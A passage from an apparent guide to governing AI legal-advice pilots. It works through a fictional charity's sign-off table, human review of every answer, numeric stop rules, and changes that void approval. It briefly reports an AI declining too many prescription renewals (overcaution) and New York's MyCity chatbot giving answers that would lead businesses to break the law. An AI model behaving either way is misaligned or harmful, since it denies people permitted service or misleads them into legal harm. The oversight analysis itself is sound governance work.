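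The remaining known fault is the answer that gave a lodger 14 days. Repairing it now would create an untested version 2.5, and the charity has only one counted test left. The director therefore keeps lodgers out of the pilot. A caseworker asks each tenant at registration whether they live in the landlord's home, and a person advises those who do. Excluding lodgers is cruder than a repair and denies them the service, but it leaves the tested system unchanged. The caseworkers who check the current service's answers get a warning about the fault the same day.

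If the solicitor had caught only half of the errors, the director would have delayed the pilot, because as many as 31 serious errors could have reached tenants, nearly four times what the charity would tolerate. A second reviewer who also caught half would still let about 16 through, and more if both tended to miss the same ones. Cutting the pilot to 100 tenants would reduce the number to about eight, but each of those tenants would face the same risk. The charity would do better to give the solicitor more time per answer or show her the sources more clearly, and then test her review again.

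### The sign-off page

The charity's page is invented, and a real one would give names instead of roles.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Proceed with conditions |
| System | Version 2.4, with the corpus of 12 October |
| Users and uses | Up to 400 registered tenants, excluding lodgers; questions on eviction, rent and repairs |
| Evidence | One serious error in 300 answers; no disclosure found; 36 of 40 planted errors caught in review |
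| Not assessed | Real client files; review over several weeks |
| Residual risk accepted | About six serious errors reaching tenants, at the upper bound and with 90 per cent caught |
| Conditions | The solicitor reads every answer before it goes out; a second lawyer reads those on eviction deadlines; caseworkers screen for lodgers; the security tester checks the logs daily for passages from another client's file |
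| Review staffing | 30 hours a week for the solicitor and two for the second lawyer, with a named deputy for each; no more than 340 questions a week |
| Redress | A telephone call the same day to any tenant who received a serious error; free help from an outside lawyer; complaints to a trustee; tenants keep all their legal rights |
| Stop rules | The five attached rules |
| Pilot dates | Starts 9 November; permission expires 31 January |
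| Signatures | Lead tester for the test; head of digital services for the repairs; director for the residual risk |

Redress is limited here because the tribunal accepts late challenges only in exceptional cases. A wrong answer from an advice charity might qualify as exceptional, but the charity cannot rely on that. Telephoning the tenant before the deadline helps more than compensating them afterwards.

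The expiry date prevents the pilot from becoming a permanent service by default. Utah's agreement with Doctronic allows one extension of up to 12 months, which the company must request at least 30 days before the first term ends. The charity's permission does not renew automatically either. To continue, the director would need the pilot's results and three new signatures.

### Stop rules

A stop rule is a condition, written before the pilot, that suspends the pilot if it is met. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in autumn 2023 to explain city rules to business owners, shows why deployers need stop rules. In 2024, testing by The Markup and the news outlet THE CITY found that some of its answers would lead businesses to break the law, such as telling them they could take a cut of their employees' tips (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

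The city kept the chatbot online. Within about a week of the first report, THE CITY (2024) found that the page described it more prominently as "a beta product" and warned users not to treat its answers as legal advice. The warnings left business owners to check the answers, although they were using the chatbot because they did not know the rules. The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict the questions the chatbot would answer. It had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report. A new mayor had called it "functionally unusable" and picked it out as a way to save money. The press coverage helped, because a member of his transition team had read it. But The Markup mentions no rule that would have required the city to suspend the chatbot at any particular level of error.

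Rules that wait for reported harm are too slow. At a meeting about the Doctronic pilot, the chair of Utah's medical board feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", KUER reports. The charity's five rules therefore also count errors that reviewers catch. The pilot stops if:

- One client's material reaches another client.
- The solicitor misses six or more of the 20 altered answers that the measurement specialist mixes into each fortnight's work.
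- Reviewers find more than 12 serious errors in four weeks of draft answers.
- Two tenants receive serious errors with the same cause.
- Nobody qualified is available to review answers for a full working day, or the head of digital services discovers a change that nobody approved.

The numbers are a compromise. If the solicitor goes on catching nine errors in ten, the second rule has about a 7 per cent chance of stopping the 12-week pilot unnecessarily. If she catches only half, it has about a 98 per cent chance of stopping the pilot at the end of the first fortnight. It is much slower to detect a decline to 75 per cent, with a 38 per cent chance in any one fortnight. As for the third rule, four weeks of answers would contain about four serious errors at the rate seen in the retest, and about 27 at the 2 per cent limit. (The altered answers never go to tenants.)

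Someone has to do this counting. Linklaters describes a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council of how six audit firms used automated tools, including AI. None of the firms formally monitored the tools' effect on audit quality. The charity's measurement specialist sends the director the figures every Monday, even when they are all zero.

Any caseworker may suspend the pilot, but only the director may restart it, after recording the reason and informing the supervising authority. During a suspension, caseworkers answer tenants' questions by telephone. Without this alternative, staff would hesitate to suspend the service, especially late on a Friday when a tenant had a deadline on Monday.

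### Changes that void the sign-off

The signatures apply to one system, used by one group for one purpose. A new language model or a new release of the same model voids them, because the 300 answers came from the tested release. The charity's contract requires the developer to give notice of any such change. If the model's provider withdraws the tested release in week seven, the pilot stops.

The corpus is harder to deal with because the law may change during the pilot. Updating the corpus keeps it correct but makes it different from the one the testers used. The charity lets its editor withdraw a document that misstates the law and add an official amendment. After an amendment, the lawyers repeat the questions the system failed before and ask 40 new ones about the changed law. Even if all 40 answers are right, the upper bound on the error rate for that subject is about 7 per cent, so the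 second lawyer reads every answer on it until the pilot ends. Larger changes, such as importing another charity's leaflets, need a new sign-off.

Extending the pilot to a new group of users also requires a new sign-off. The test questions reflected what the charity's own tenants ask, so the results may not hold for lodgers, another charity's clients or lawyers preparing court documents.

Giving the assistant new powers to act would require an entirely new red-teaming scope. At present, it writes drafts that a solicitor can discard. If the developer let it send emails or file challenges with the tribunal, a wrong answer could do harm before anyone read it.

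Some changes look like routine adjustments. In the Utah pilot, physicians judged the AI overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew, and a Doctronic co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be right, but the 91 per cent agreement rate was measured before any such tuning. The company also hopes to add drugs to the permitted list after showing that the system is safe. A legal deployer that relaxes a filter because its assistant declines too many questions is making the same kind of change as tuning the Utah system, and should retest the assistant before real users get its answers.

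Reducing human review can increase the risk even if the software doesn't change. Utah plans to reduce physician review of AI-driven prescription renewals in phases. Physicians first approve every renewal, then review renewals soon after the system issues them, and finally check a random sample. Each step is conditional on evidence of safety. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the initial review covers the first 250 patients. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of dangerous renewals would still be about 1.2 per cent.

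Utah is extending this approach. In October 2026, it announced new clinical pilots with outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). In one pilot, prescribers will initially check refills before patients receive them, and later check them only afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

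Phased review suits some legal work, such as sorting documents that a lawyer will read again anyway. It is a poor fit for answers about eviction deadlines, because a tenant may give up as soon as she reads a wrong one. If the charity's solicitor checked only one answer in ten and caught 90 per cent of the serious errors in those, about 57 of the 63 possible errors would reach tenants. The charity therefore requires new evidence and three new signatures for any reduction in review, as it would for a new model.
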